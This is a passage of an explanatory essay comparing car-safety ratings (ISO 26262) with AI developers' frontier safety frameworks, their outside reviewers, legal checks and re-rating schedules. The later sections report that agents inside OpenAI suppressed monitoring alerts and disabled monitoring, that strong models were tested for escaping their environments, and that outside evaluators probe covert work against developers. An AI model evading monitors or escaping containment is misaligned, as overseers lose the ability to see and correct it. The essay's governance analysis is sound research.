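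An ASIL depends on three such judgments. If two engineers agreed on each rating 75% of the time, independently, they would agree on all three only 42% of the time, though different ratings can still produce the same level. Carmakers reduce these differences with guidance figures, a shared catalogue of driving situations and team discussion. A team can also pressure a dissenter into silence, so it helps to record who disagreed and why.

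### Who checks an AI tier

At an AI company, the first check comes from its own staff. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review judgments about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and a board committee may oversee them. A carmaker that follows ISO 26262, by contrast, must have a confirmation review. Who does this work at OpenAI is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times described the company's preparedness team as disbanded in July, and that OpenAI says the team remains.

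Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of its policy and, since early 2026, ask informally whether something might be a breach. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust also receives regular briefings. When the trust requests an outside review of a risk report, Anthropic selects the reviewers and the trust approves them. The trust can therefore reject a lenient reviewer, but it depends on Anthropic to propose a strict one.

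In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
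- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish its findings.

This access is much deeper than a tester gets through a public product. But none of the four assignments is to check a capability rating such as Astra's, so the tier still depends on OpenAI's own judgment.

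OpenAI links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

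Fining a developer for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. OpenAI's document under the California law is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so stricter promises that appear only in the *Preparedness Framework* may fall outside the law. A state can avoid part of this problem by requiring audits, as Illinois does in SB 315, because the developer then doesn't decide whether anyone checks.

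| Check | Does it bind? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation review of an ASIL | Needed to comply with ISO 26262, which is itself voluntary | 2011 |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Yes, and following the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with fines | 1 January 2026 |
| The trust's powers over outside reviews at Anthropic | Only through Anthropic's own policy | 29 April 2026 |
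| White House accord | No | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Only through OpenAI's agreements with them | November 2026 |

A court may also examine a company's ratings after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the company used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. The case could reveal how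 OpenAI judged the models before the test, but months too late to help Hugging Face.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks published by developers against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant that a framework didn't mention a practice, 50% that it addressed the practice moderately, and 100% that it could hardly do better. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored the fourth, governance, and two more reviewed everything.

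| Group of criteria | Median company | Highest company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would therefore score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, the area where a confirmation review would belong. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. None had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so the value of OpenAI's new agreements will depend partly on whether the evaluators can publish findings the company would prefer to withhold.

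The low scores don't prove that the companies are careless, because Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks. A company with good unpublished practices would score badly, and breaking good promises wouldn't lower a company's score. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a framework included a process without judging how good the process was, so a threshold set far too high could still earn marks for being clearly defined.

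The choice of benchmark affects the results too. The criteria come from the framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, and both researchers also worked on the scoring. SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%. The paper discloses this.

Other assessors have reached different rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also counts factors such as published safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Part of the difference comes from what they chose to measure, so neither score works as a general grade for safety. The individual criteria in Stelling and colleagues' paper are more useful, because it gives a quotation and a reason for each score, and a company can respond to each one. The scores also predate Anthropic's version 3.0.

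### When to rate a model again

Cars change little between the hazard analysis and the showroom, but an AI model's abilities change throughout training and can change again after release.

| Moment | What may have changed | A developer's rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training starts or resumes | The planned size and method of training | OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues |
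| At checkpoints | The model's abilities | Naver tests every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance |
| Before wider use | Who uses the model and what it can reach | OpenAI requires a safety review between research, internal use and outside release |
| After release | Tools, further training and ways of prompting | Microsoft tests again at least every six months |
| After an incident or a new threat | What people know about the danger | OpenAI updates its report on a model if an incident undermines its reasons for accepting the risk |

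A model is hardest to rate before training, because it can't be tested yet. Carmakers can rate a brake before they build it, since the rating depends on traffic and drivers, which already exist. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that left a margin for a sixfold scale-up, so that a model wouldn't pass a threshold between two tests. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that nobody could yet predict it with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead.

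The rules for released models are looser. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't changed materially, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids duplicate work when the new model arrives on time, but releases can be delayed. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, and a company that keeps planning to release a model within a month could go a long time without updating an old report.

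The same framework has a more useful rule for deciding when a rating has expired. OpenAI records why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. If the reasoning assumes that the model can't browse the internet, for example, the rating must be redone as soon as the model gets a browser, even if no review is due. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less on accounting for improvements like this made after training.

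### Two editions in seven years

ISO 26262 was published in 2011 and revised in 2018, and it is due for a third edition. ISO moved the part on hazard analysis to its "to be revised" stage in July 2024. This pace suits a hazard like brake failure, which was about as dangerous in 2018 as in 2011.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, the length grows about 2.8-fold between two six-monthly checks and eightfold in a year, which is the longest that OpenAI allows between assessments of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In the seven years between the first two ISO editions, it would grow about two-million-fold. A seven-year cycle would plainly be too slow, even though the trend shouldn't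 be extrapolated that far and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

AI developers revise faster. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them within about three months. But if the definition of a tier keeps changing, nobody can compare this year's rating with last year's. Carmakers avoid this by changing some parts of their rating system more often than others. The table that turns three ratings into an ASIL did not change in the 2018 revision, and the German industry can update its catalogue of driving situations without changing the table. AI developers could similarly keep a threshold fixed for several years and replace the tests for it every few months.

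### OpenAI's rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Most of the document dated from 2023, and Axios reported that models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds envisioned in it. OpenAI presented the revision as part of a wider tightening, not just a reaction to Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that outside organisations would help.

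As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of the document. During reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires classifiers that monitor the model's internal signals as it produces each piece of text. The classifiers should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add about 20% to the computing cost, which is some evidence that OpenAI takes the change seriously. By November, OpenAI also considered it right to train frontier models without live internet access, and was having its strongest models try to escape from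 their test environments.

These controls need checking as well. According to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Anyone who had lowered their estimate of the remaining risk because of the monitors would have had to redo it within weeks.

Until the new framework appears, outsiders can't tell which of these measures are commitments and which are habits that OpenAI could drop when computing power runs short. They also can't tell whether the framework will redefine High and Critical. If it does, OpenAI should rate Astra again under the new definitions and publish both results. Otherwise a later model could get a lower rating than Astra only because the definitions had changed.

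OpenAI's 30 November proposal for industry-wide limits includes regular reviews of those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Under such a scheme, raising a limit would be legitimate if the evidence about safeguards came before the change.

### Signs that a rating is failing

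Changing a threshold just after a model reaches it is a bad sign. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, who describe the episode, found other commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

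OpenAI's revision of April 2025 is less clear-cut. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that the new clause about rivals let it consider releasing even a model with "critical risk". Safety experts were divided over the update. The revision loosened a limit, but OpenAI made it publicly and ten months before any of its models reached High in cybersecurity.

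In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that rushing makes tests worse, which is a fair reason to allow more time, but doubling the interval is more than a three-day delay required. Because Anthropic published both the lapse and the reason, readers can judge the change for themselves.

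Missing reasons are harder to notice than changed thresholds. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining why their frameworks leave out certain dangers, and no company published severity or probability scores for the dangers it covers. Cohere, which came last overall, at least says it leaves out AI systems that copy themselves because it considers the studies of that danger immature. Someone who disagrees can cite a better study, but most of the other frameworks give no argument to answer.

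Serious incidents in low tiers may also mean that a rating is wrong, but counting them can mislead. Suppose a company has 90 systems in its low tier and ten in its high tier, and records eight incidents in the low tier and one in the high tier. The rates are almost the same, at about 9% and 10%, which could mean that the tiers don't separate dangerous systems from safe ones, or that the stricter safeguards in the high tier are working. To find out which, the company would have to compare how bad the incidents were and what the safeguards had stopped.

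Even a death caused by a function rated QM doesn't prove the rating wrong, because a fault that could kill somebody still gets QM if the situation is rare enough and drivers can easily cope. A capability threshold is different, because a single event can show that a model has crossed it. If a model rated below High carries out a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected network by itself, its rating was wrong, and the developer should re-rate every model it cleared with the same tests.
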